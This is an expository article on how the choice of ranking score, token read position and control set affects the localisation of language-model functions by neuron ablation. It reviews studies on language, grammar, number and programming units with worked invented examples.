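# How the choice of ranking, token position and control set affects the localisation of language-model functions by ablation

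## How a function is localised by silencing neurons

Localisation by ablation is a method for finding which parts of a language model an ability depends on. A researcher picks a small share of the numbers that the model computes between input and output, silences them by setting them to an uninformative value such as zero, and measures how much worse the model becomes at a task that requires the ability, for instance telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones or solving arithmetic problems. If performance drops sharply, and silencing an equally large random share barely changes it, the researcher concludes that the ability depends specifically on the chosen share. Neurologists have long drawn the same kind of inference from patients with brain injuries, but an experimenter working on a model can also choose where the damage goes and reverse it afterwards.

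Three choices can change the result: the score used to rank the units, the token at which the researcher reads them, and the set of units used for comparison. Researchers often describe each choice in no more than a sentence of the methods section.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). A common word is usually one token, but the tokeniser splits an invented word such as "blalk" into several because the vocabulary has no entry for it. Each token has an embedding, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and the rest of the model operates on these vectors.

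The rest of the model is a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3 has 32 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Because attention cannot draw on later tokens, only the last token of a sentence can combine information from the whole sentence.

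The neurons are in the feed-forward part. A neuron $u$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with a fixed pattern $v_u$ and passes the result through a non-linear function $g$. The outcome is one number per token, the neuron's activation $n_u$. That number scales a second fixed vector $w_u$, and the sum over all neurons is what the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream:

$$n_u = g(x \cdot v_u), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

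Setting $n_u$ to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged. All later computation then uses the altered sum.

Many localisation studies do not rank neurons in this strict sense. They rank coordinates of the residual stream, read at the output of each layer. "Unit" can refer to either. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream removes everything the embedding and all earlier layers have added there, which is a larger change than removing one neuron's term. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) tried both and found that silencing random attention and feed-forward units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while silencing random coordinates of the layer outputs reduced it more. There is also less reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the function $g$ acts on each neuron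 separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful, but no comparable operation acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream.

### The procedure

The usual design runs as follows.

1. Choose two kinds of prompt. One kind engages the function. The other resembles it in length and, as far as possible, in everything else, but does not engage the function.
2. Run both kinds through the model and record every unit's activation at some read position, typically the last token or an average over all tokens.
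3. Give each unit a score. Most often this is its contrast, the difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt, relative to how much the activation varies anyway.
4. Rank the units by score and take the top $k$ per cent, often 1%. This is the selected set.
5. Ablate the selected set: hold its activations at zero, or at their average, while the model takes a test of the function on fresh material.
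6. Subtract the score from that of the intact model.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with control sets of the same size, usually random ones.

Up to step 4 the evidence is only correlational. A unit may respond strongly to sentences even if nothing later in the model uses its response, so the ranking only identifies candidates, which the ablation then tests. Step 7 is needed because removing any hundred or thousand units may make a model worse at nearly everything. Zero is the simplest value to use in step 5, but a standing objection to zero ablation is that a unit may seldom take that value when the model runs normally.

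Researchers can also test units without ranking them first. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) zeroes one unit at a time and uses the change in accuracy as that unit's importance. This directly measures the effect of silencing each unit, but it requires a full test per unit, and even a small model has tens of thousands of units. A contrast ranking needs only one pass over a few hundred short prompts, which is probably much of the reason it is popular.

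Steps 1 to 4 come from brain imaging, where they are called a functional localiser. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) scanned 37 volunteers while presenting sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. They wanted to find the language areas in each brain separately, because these areas vary slightly in position between people and group averages blur them. They chose non-words because cruder comparisons, such as reading a text against looking at a cross, probably also pick up regions unrelated to language. They also warned that defining a region and measuring its response on the same data biases the result, which is why step 5 uses fresh material. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, taking the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values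 within each of several broad regions. In language models, researchers can also silence the neurons they select, which fMRI can't do because it only records activity.

### The language-network study

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the design to language models in *The LLM Language Network*, a preprint later published in the NAACL 2025 proceedings. They used the neuroscientists' own material, 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, each twelve items long. Because tokenisers split non-words into pieces, they cut every input off at twelve tokens to keep the two kinds equally long. They then recorded the units' activations at the last remaining token. This token falls at or near the end of a plain sentence, but it must often fall well before the end of a list of non-words.

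The units were coordinates of the residual stream at the output of each layer. LLaMA-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, has 131,072 of them, so the top 1% comes to 1,310. The score was Welch's t, computed on the magnitude of each unit's activation:

$$t_u = \frac{\bar a_{u,\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{u,\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{\,s^2_{u,\text{sentences}}/240 \;+\; s^2_{u,\text{non-words}}/240\,}}$$

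Here $\bar a$ is the mean magnitude over the 240 items of one kind and $s^2$ is its variance. The method selects only units with large positive scores, so it never selects a unit that responds reliably more to non-words than to sentences. The score also uses magnitudes, which have no sign, so a unit that sits at +2 for every sentence and at −2 for every list of non-words has a contrast of zero, even though it separates the two kinds perfectly.

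AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units in 18 models and silenced the language units in ten of them, from GPT-2 Large to a LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters. They then tested the ten models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, two collections of grammar tests, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model scores a point when it gives the correct version the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. For comparison, they silenced three random sets of the same size in each model, drawn from the units outside the selected set.

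The effect is large. With only 0.125% of units silenced, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d (a difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.8 for the language units against 0.1 for random ones. Averaging their per-model scores gives a loss of about 12.3 points against 0.3. At 1% the losses look like this, with each score the average over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Intact score | Loss, top 1% silenced | Loss, random 1% silenced |
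|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean of all ten models | 73.3 | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Silencing the language units reduces some models to about chance level on BLiMP, with LLaMA-2-13B dropping from 85% to 51%. The text they generate can also break down. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact model continues with the lazy dog, as do most models with random units silenced, but Mistral-7B without its language units repeats the word "fool". The effect also depends on the share of units silenced, and this varies by model. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct loses 1.6 points at 0.125% and 21 at 1%, while Gemma-2B already loses 24 at 0.125%.

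Silencing a random 1% of units also lowers Gemma-2B's score by 9.5 points, though silencing 0.5% lowers it by less than one point. In the printed examples for random units, the model writes that the fox jumps over a lazy lamb. The 9.5 is an average over three random sets, and the published tables give only averages, so the three losses could be similar, or one could be very large and the other two small. This uncertainty hardly matters for the language result, because the gap between language units and random units is so wide, but it would matter a great deal if the gap were three or four points.

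In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) later applied the same method to a narrower target, each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. They contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences at the last token, ranking units on half of the sentence pairs and testing on the other half. Zeroing the top 1% of units in seven models caused an average loss of 7.61 points, against 1.68 for four random sets. Mean ablation also caused larger losses for the selected units than for random ones.

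The losses behind this average vary widely, from 20.91 points for Gemma to 0.76 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's loss is smaller than the average loss from silencing random units across the seven models. The preprint, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), also compares selected and random units at other shares. When 0.5% of units are silenced, the losses are 5.34 points for the selected units and 0.97 for random ones. At 5% they are 15.17 and 12.72, so silencing more units does more damage but, beyond some point, makes the result less informative, because a random set does nearly as much harm as the selected one.

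### Notation

Write $D(S, f)$ for the damage to function $f$ when a set of units $S$ is silenced, that is, the intact model's score on a test of $f$ minus the score with $S$ silenced. With control sets $C_1, \dots, C_m$, the excess over controls is

$$D(S, f) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D(C_i, f)$$

For LLaMA-2-13B in the table above this is 38.9 − 2.9, or 36 points. For GPT-2 XL it is just under 11.

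The set $S$ in the formula contains the top share $k$ of units under a particular ranking $r$ at a particular read position $p$, so it should be written $S(r, p, k)$. If a unit is very active in the middle of a sentence and quiet by the end, an average over tokens may place it in the top 1%, while a reading at the last token leaves it out. If a unit's activation flips sign between the two kinds of prompt, a score on signed activations may select it, but a score on magnitudes will not. In either case $D(S, f)$ can change although the model, the prompts and the test have stayed the same.

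The excess also depends on how many control sets there are and which units the researcher draws them from. If the controls come from units that the ranking did not select, as in the language-network study, the ranking and the read position also affect how much damage the controls do. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that some of these unselected units may also be selective for language, which would make the controls more damaging and the excess, if anything, too small.

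The code from AlKhamissi and colleagues has settings for the share of units to select, whether to read the last token or average over all tokens, the percentile band from which to take units, and the random seed. They read the last token to find language units, but averaged over all tokens to find units that support demanding reasoning and units that support inferences about what other people believe. They also used fewer prompts for these two functions, with 100 per kind for reasoning and ten per kind for beliefs. The results were mixed, with specialised units in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for beliefs, though *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) later reported a more favourable result for social reasoning. These experiments don't establish that social reasoning is less localised than language, because the token position and the amount of data changed along with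 the function, and any of the three could explain the difference.

### Selective effects and double dissociation

Even if silencing the selected units impairs a function much more than silencing control units does, the selected units may not serve that function in particular, because the model might need them for everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails at any task posed in words. By contrast, patients with damage confined to the language areas of the brain can often still calculate and reason.

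An effect is selective when silencing a set $S$ damages the target function $f$ more than it damages other functions $g$, so that $D(S, f) > D(S, g)$. Here, a function is localised when silencing its selected set damages it more than silencing control sets does, and the effect is selective. The language result clearly meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second.

A selective effect in one direction also has a weakness, shown here with invented numbers. Let $A$ be the set of neurons selected for function $f$ and $B$ the set selected for function $g$, with two possible outcomes of silencing $B$.

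| Silenced set | Loss on $f$ | Loss on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 20 | 4 |
| $B$, first outcome | 5 | 15 |
| $B$, second outcome | 14 | 9 |
| Random controls, mean | 2 | 2 |

The row for $A$ is not enough by itself to show that $A$ serves $f$. If silencing $B$, the units selected for $g$, also harms $f$ more than $g$ (the second outcome), $f$ may simply be fragile, perhaps because its test is harder or its score has further to fall, so that many kinds of serious damage show up there. Fragility of $f$ cannot explain the first outcome, in which silencing $B$ harms $g$ more than $f$. When this occurs and silencing $A$ harms $f$ more than $g$, the pattern is called a double dissociation. The idea is older than language models, and Tuckute and colleagues mention that a double dissociation between recognising faces and recognising objects helped to motivate the standard localiser for faces.

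Real data can fall between the two outcomes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected Chinese-specific and English-specific neurons in 17 models, silenced each set, and measured the loss on 44 held-out sentences per language. Silencing the Chinese set hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but silencing the English set did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The interaction, which adds the two selective effects, was still significantly positive in all 17 models. A large effect for one set can make this sum positive even when the other set's effect is weak or reversed. In the invented table, combining $A$ with the second outcome for $B$ gives (20 − 4) + (9 − 14) = 11, a positive interaction without a double dissociation. The asymmetry between the two languages also flipped when the neurons were ranked by a different score.

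## Ranking neurons by contrast, activity or effect

Researchers can rank units by how differently they respond to two kinds of prompt, how active they are, or how much the model's output depends on them. A unit may rank high on one measure and near the bottom on another, so the choice of measure determines which units researchers ablate. In some experiments, this choice has also changed the conclusion.

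### Contrast scores

The simplest score is the raw difference between two means. If $\bar a_{u,1}$ is the mean activation of unit $u$ over prompts that engage the function, and $\bar a_{u,0}$ is its mean over the comparison prompts, the raw difference is

$$d_u = \bar a_{u,1} - \bar a_{u,0}$$

The raw difference between a unit's mean activations on the two kinds of prompt depends on how large its activations usually are. If a unit ranges between −50 and 50 whatever the prompt, its two means can easily differ by 3 by chance, even with a hundred prompts of each kind. If a unit always stays between 0 and 1, its means can't differ by more than 1, even if it separates the two kinds perfectly. Ranking by raw difference therefore tends to select units with large activations and to miss reliable units with small ones.

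Dividing by the spread removes this dependence on scale. Welch's t, the score in the language-network study, divides the difference by its standard error. If there are $n$ prompts of each kind and the unit's standard deviation $s_u$ is the same for both, the score reduces to

$$t_u = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\;\frac{d_u}{s_u}$$

With 240 prompts of each kind, the factor in front is about 11 for every unit, so the order depends only on $d_u/s_u$. A high value means that the difference is consistent, but not necessarily large. A unit that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 on nearly every relevant prompt will outrank one that moves from 1 to 4 on most of them, even though such a small change may have no effect on later layers.

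Both scores have a sign. To remove it, researchers can take the absolute value of each activation before comparing the two kinds of prompt, or compare signed activations and take the absolute value of the final score. Four invented units show that these methods differ. P, Q and R each have a constant activation for each kind of prompt. S has an activation of constant size that is positive on half the prompts and negative on the other half.

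| Unit | Target prompts | Comparison prompts | Signed difference | Absolute activations, then difference | Signed difference, then absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | −2 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | −3 | −1 | −2 | +2 | 2 |
| R | −1 | −3 | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| S | ±4 | ±1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

Taking the absolute value of each activation before computing the contrast ranks S and Q highest and misses P. Taking the absolute value of the contrast itself finds P, Q and R but misses S, whose activations on the target prompts become both more positive and more negative. The distinction disappears for a neuron whose activation is never negative, but it matters for coordinates of the residual stream, which can take either sign.

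Like the language-network study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes the absolute values of activations before scoring units, then keeps only the units with the highest scores. This excludes units that respond more strongly to grammatical errors than to correct sentences, although a model could well use such units to lower the probability of a faulty sentence. Taking the absolute value of the final score would include them.

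Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether this ranking only picks out units with unusually large or variable activations. They took grammatical sentences alone, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ranked the units on this meaningless contrast in two separate batches. The two selected sets shared 1.03% of their units, close to the 1% expected by chance. With the real labels, the overlap was between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon, so the score does pick up something about grammar. But silencing the selected units did not cause significantly larger losses for phenomena whose selected sets were more reproducible.

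The cut-off matters as well as the score. The losses given earlier for this study exceed those for random sets by 4.4 points when 0.5% of units are silenced, 5.9 points at 1%, and only 2.5 at 5%. The excess also shrinks when the replacement value changes. With mean ablation at 1%, the loss is 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random units, an excess of about 2. Every ablated unit received the same value, an average over all units in all layers, which may have been far from the normal value for some units.

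### Activity and effect

Activation magnitude is the average size of a unit's activation, $m_u = \overline{|a_u|}$. It is computed without comparison prompts, so it can't distinguish a unit that serves the function from one that is highly active on all text. Subtracting the unit's magnitude on comparison prompts gives a contrast score.

None of the scores so far uses any information about what happens after the unit. The gradient supplies this. Let $L$ be the model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient $\partial L/\partial a_u$ is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, silencing the unit would change the loss by

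$$L(a_u = 0) - L(a_u) \approx -\,a_u\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_u}$$

Activation times gradient therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute value of this product, but replaces the loss with the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, the 40 neurons with the highest average score on arithmetic prompts included between 61% and 93% of the neurons for addition that other researchers had found by a different method.

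A score can also combine the gradient with a contrast. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. They score each neuron by

$$\left(a_u^{\text{original}} - a_u^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_u}$$

where $M$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. A contrast score would rank them highly, but here their gradient is close to zero and so is their score. A neuron that does affect the verb but has the same activation on both prompts also scores zero.

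The sign matters for gradient scores too. Han and colleagues keep only neurons with positive scores, whose activation supports the right answer. A ranking that ignores the sign also selects neurons that work against the right answer. Silencing those can improve performance and offset part of the damage from silencing the rest.

Gradient scores can also miss a neuron's effect, because they assume that the loss changes at a constant rate with activation. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 lowers the loss, and raising it further has no effect. At an activation of 5, the gradient and the score are both zero, but silencing the neuron would remove the whole benefit. Integrated gradients needs more computation but would detect this effect, because it averages the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation.

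The effects of single neurons also do not necessarily add up, so even testing each neuron directly can be a poor guide to what a set of them does together. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several can seriously disrupt the prediction. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), silencing a whole group of 100 neurons had a positive effect for 90% of the 50 groups tested, but the sum of the members' separate effects was negative for all 50. The separate effects were also hardly reproducible from one half of the data to the other.

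### Four neurons in four orders

The next table compares the main scores on four invented neurons. The spread is the standard deviation, and the last column is the absolute value of activation times gradient.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Spread | Difference ÷ spread | Absolute difference | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.5 | **+2.0** | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | **+3** | 6 | +0.5 | 3 | 0.4 |
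| C | −4 | 4 | −1.0 | **4** | 0.6 |
| D | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.1 | **2.0** |

Each neuron comes first under one of the scores. B has the largest raw difference, although this is only half its spread. A has the highest signed standardised score because it is the most consistent. C has the largest absolute difference, though it responds more to the comparison prompts and comes last under both signed scores. D has the largest effect on the output, though it hardly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

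How much this disagreement matters depends on the cut-off. If the selected set contains two neurons, ranking by either the raw difference or the signed standardised score selects A and B, so the order of the two does not matter. Ranking by the gradient score selects C and D instead. If the gradient estimates were accurate and additive, silencing A and B would have an effect of 0.5, compared with 2.6 for C and D. A researcher who ranked by the standardised score might conclude that the function is not localised, when they had silenced the wrong half of the neurons.

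### Language and number neurons

The Chinese and English neurons in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* are a real case of this kind. In the main experiment, Wu, Zhao and Chen ranked neurons in models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters by the average of $|a_u \cdot \partial L/\partial a_u|$ over 32 of the 44 sentences in each language. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons and measured how much the loss rose on the other 12 sentences in each language. As a check, they repeated the experiment in nine models but ranked neurons by activation magnitude, taking each neuron's highest activation in a sentence and comparing the averages for the two languages.

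| Ranking score | Models tested | Silencing Chinese neurons hurts Chinese significantly more | Silencing English neurons hurts English significantly more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Activation magnitude | 9 | 7 | 7 |

With the gradient ranking, the extra harm to Chinese ranges from 1.0 in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it is stable when the share of silenced neurons varies between 0.05% and 1%. On one example sentence in Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the Chinese neurons raised the average surprisal (the loss on a single token) by 10.7 nats, compared with 0.5 for an English sentence. The extra harm to English from silencing the English neurons scatters around zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, silencing them hurt Chinese more than English, by 4.2.

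Under the activation ranking, the Chinese effect is no longer significant in two Qwen models, and the English effect is significant in seven of the nine models tested. By these counts the asymmetry has disappeared, although Wu, Zhao and Chen describe it as flipped. This test covers only about half of the models, so the two rows of the table are not directly comparable, but the choice of models can't explain the whole change. Even if all five models with a significant English effect under the first ranking were among the nine, at least two others must have gained one when the score changed.

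The proposed explanation is that a neuron can be highly active for a language even though little of the output depends on it. This is plausible, but part of the change could also arise because one score averages over the tokens of a sentence and the other takes the maximum. With 12 test sentences per language, some borderline results could also reverse with different sentences.

The interaction described earlier is positive in all 17 models under the gradient ranking. In Llama-3.1-70B, it is positive only because the Chinese effect of 8.8 outweighs the English effect of −4.2. A double dissociation holds in five of the 17 models. The evidence supports the claim that most models contain some language-specific neurons, but it doesn't settle which language is more localised.

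The same paper has a second example, in which the score affects what kind of neuron a researcher finds. Wu, Zhao and Chen gave the models the prompt "The number is $n$", with $n$ from 1 to 40, and found neurons whose activation depends on $n$ in all 17 models. For the best neuron in each model, the correlation between activation and $n$ on held-out numbers is between 0.68 and 0.98.

When they ranked neurons by this linear correlation, the top neurons were all monotonic, with activations that rose or fell steadily with the number. None had a bell-shaped response that peaked at a middle value, although neuroscientists have described such number neurons in the brain. A linear correlation could hardly have produced any other result. If a neuron's activation peaks at 20.5 and falls off equally on both sides, it is the same at $n$ and $41-n$, so its correlation with $n$ over the range 1 to 40 is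 exactly zero. The neuron may therefore rank last even if the number fully determines its activation.

They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can have a peak, predicted their activation on held-out numbers. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the curve's turning point was well inside the range and the curve fitted clearly better than a straight line. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model, sometimes in the thousands. Their share of the top 30 ranged from 43% in Llama-3.1-70B to zero in five of the seven Qwen models. These shares depend on the thresholds, but under linear selection the share is zero at any threshold.

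At least some of these neurons seem to respond to quantity rather than to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, their response curves for numerals and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen", correlate at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen did not silence the number neurons, so this experiment concerns only the ranking step, but it shows that a score can exclude a whole class of neurons before any ablation.

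### Tests of the scores by ablation

Ablation can also test how well a score identifies the units that matter. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this for general language modelling in five models. They ablated rows of the models' weight matrices. Each row produces one output number in an attention or feed-forward layer, and zeroing the row ablates that output. For each score, they zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. If a score is good, perplexity should barely rise when the lowest-ranked rows are zeroed and rise sharply when the highest-ranked rows are.

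The scores included two that use the weights (their average size, and their size multiplied by that of the inputs), the mean activation, and two attribution methods. One of these was integrated gradients. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed to it. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has a perplexity of 16.5 when intact, zeroing 5% of rows gave these results:

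| Score | Perplexity, lowest-ranked 5% zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked 5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 993 | 15,100 |
| Weight size | 13,100 | 52,100 |
| Weight size × input size | 844 | 8,314 |
| Mean activation | 430 | 298,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 21 | 387,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 260,000 |

The attribution methods are far better at finding rows that the model can do without. The advantage persists when more rows are zeroed and in larger models. With 30% of rows zeroed in LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity is 98 for integrated gradients, 830 for relevance propagation and about 140,000 for mean activation. Mean activation nevertheless produces nearly the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

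The advantage is much less clear at the top of the ranking, which is the part that localisation studies silence. In the table, silencing the rows with the highest mean activation does slightly more damage than silencing those chosen by integrated gradients. At 30% in LLaMA-3.2-3B, silencing the top rows by relevance propagation even gave a lower perplexity than silencing a random set (126,000 against 150,000), though a model with either value is useless, so the difference means little. Eswar and colleagues therefore give a strong reason to distrust low activity as a sign that a unit is dispensable, but a weaker reason to distrust high activity as a sign that a unit matters. The random entries in the table come from the two ends of a random order and should differ only by chance, yet they differ by a factor of fifteen.

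General language modelling is also an easier target than a particular function. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B on programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP+ and silenced the top five in each layer. They then tested the model on those problems, on a second programming benchmark (HumanEval+), on mathematics (MATH-500) and on general knowledge (MMLU-Redux). For feed-forward neurons the accuracies, in per cent, were:

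| Ranking score | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Activation × gradient | 10.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 74.9 | 83.5 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| Mean activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| RACE | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 81.8 |

Ablating the neurons selected by activation times gradient does great damage, but to every task. If the experiment had included only programming tests, it would have seemed to localise programming ability strongly. The score used no comparison prompts, so it could not filter out neurons that all tasks need. Ablating the neurons selected by relevance propagation, a method from the same broad family, did almost no damage to any task.

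The method that gives the paper its name uses no gradients. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the alignment between the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream and the total update of its layer part:

$$e_u = a_u\,\left(w_u \cdot \hat d\right)$$

Here $w_u$ is the neuron's output vector and $\hat d$ is the direction of the whole update, scaled to length one. A neuron scores well if it pushes in the same direction as the rest of its layer. Wang and colleagues average this score over many tokens and subtract a penalty for inconsistency, much as a standardised score does. They estimate the extra computation at 0.6 times that of an ordinary forward pass, compared with 144 times for the gradient score.

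The resulting damage is more selective, but odd. Performance on HumanEval+ drops to zero, while MBPP+, the benchmark used to rank the neurons, loses only eight points. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so a general loss of programming ability should show up in both. The ablation may instead have broken something narrower, such as the way the model continues a particular format. Ranking by plain mean activation produces almost the same pattern, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to the new ranking score.

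Wang and colleagues found that their scores increase with depth, so they took a fixed number of neurons from each layer. A single list for the whole model would have consisted mostly of neurons from late layers. Raw differences and mean activations have the same problem in any model whose activations grow from layer to layer. Dividing by the spread largely avoids it.

### Preference and importance

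The concern that a unit can respond to something without the model using the response predates today's large models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied it in multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words and represents each word by 768 numbers, or units, in each layer. They ranked these units for attributes such as tense, number and gender. Two rankings came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the attribute from the units. The third used a contrast score, the absolute difference in mean activation between, say, past-tense and present-tense words, summed over all pairs of values if the attribute had more than two.

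The rankings differed little under ablation. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 units in a layer with no effect on the output. In some settings, zeroing units from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing them from the top, the opposite of what a valid ranking should produce.

They then shifted the selected units towards the average for another value of the attribute, for example from masculine to feminine, instead of zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units by the contrast ranking turned 37% of the words into the same word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 units produced no such errors. Shifting the top units of every ranking had more effect than shifting the bottom units, which had none. The rankings had contained useful information that zero ablation failed to reveal.

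The contrast score also did best overall in these tests, although the probes had been better at predicting the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the contrast score tends to find units that the model uses. But the test favoured this score, because each unit was shifted in proportion to the difference between its two means, which is also what the score ranks by. Its top units therefore received the largest shifts and its bottom units the smallest, so some of its success came from the design of the intervention.

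Defenders of contrast scores can reply that the scores were meant to measure preference, not causal importance. A contrast score shows which units respond more to sentences than to non-words, or more to correct grammar than to errors. The brain-imaging localiser also measured preference, which is worth knowing for its own sake. Ablation then tests whether the selected units matter causally, so finding that some do not is no objection to the score.

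The reply is fair, also because two independent measurements agree when silencing units ranked by preference does exceptional damage. If the units are instead ranked by their estimated effect on a task and then silenced on the same task, a large loss mainly confirms that the estimate was good. Han and colleagues leave out every case in which the neurons and the test come from the same task, because an effect there would be trivial, and test whether silencing neurons selected for one task also impairs performance on others.

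However, a contrast score that measures only preference can support a positive finding but not a negative one. If silencing the preferred units does no more harm than silencing random ones, the function may be spread across the model, or it may depend on a few units like D in the invented example, which hardly prefer the target prompts. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares contrast-ranked units with random units and with the least active ones, and its results are ambiguous in this way whenever ablating the contrast-ranked units does no more harm than ablating the others. Repeating the ablation with a gradient ranking would help distinguish the two explanations.

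## The token position at which neurons are read

A neuron outputs a number at every token, so ranking neurons requires a rule for turning perhaps twenty activations per prompt into one. Researchers usually use the activation at the last token, the activation at a particular word, or the average over all tokens. These rules can select different neurons even when the score and prompts are the same.

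### Reading, silencing and measuring

An ablation experiment involves three kinds of token position that are easy to confuse. The read position is the token at which the researcher records the activations used to rank the units. The silenced positions are the tokens at which the researcher sets the selected units to zero. The measured position is the token whose probability the researcher uses to measure the damage.

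Suppose a researcher studies subject-verb agreement with sentences such as "The keys on the table are old". They might rank units by their activations at "old", silence the top-ranked ones throughout the sentence, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". This ranking would miss a neuron that is active only at "keys", even if the model needs it to choose "are". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* could miss units in the same way, because it reads them at the last token, while the BLiMP test depends on the probability of the whole sentence, and the correct and incorrect versions often diverge well before the end. The losses it reports may therefore understate how much agreement depends on a small set of units.

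Other designs read or silence neurons at different tokens. *On Emergent Social World Models* and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* both look for units behind social reasoning, but the first reads them at the last token before the answer and the second averages over the whole prompt. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) averages each neuron's activation over a text, then zeroes the selected neurons at every token except the first. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) silences neurons only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

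*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) silences attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) instead of neurons, and varies the token positions at which it does so. It first silences a set of heads at every token of the prompt and the answer. It then restores their normal outputs throughout the prompt, so that the heads are silenced only while the model generates the answer. This separates the heads' role in processing the prompt from their role in producing the answer.

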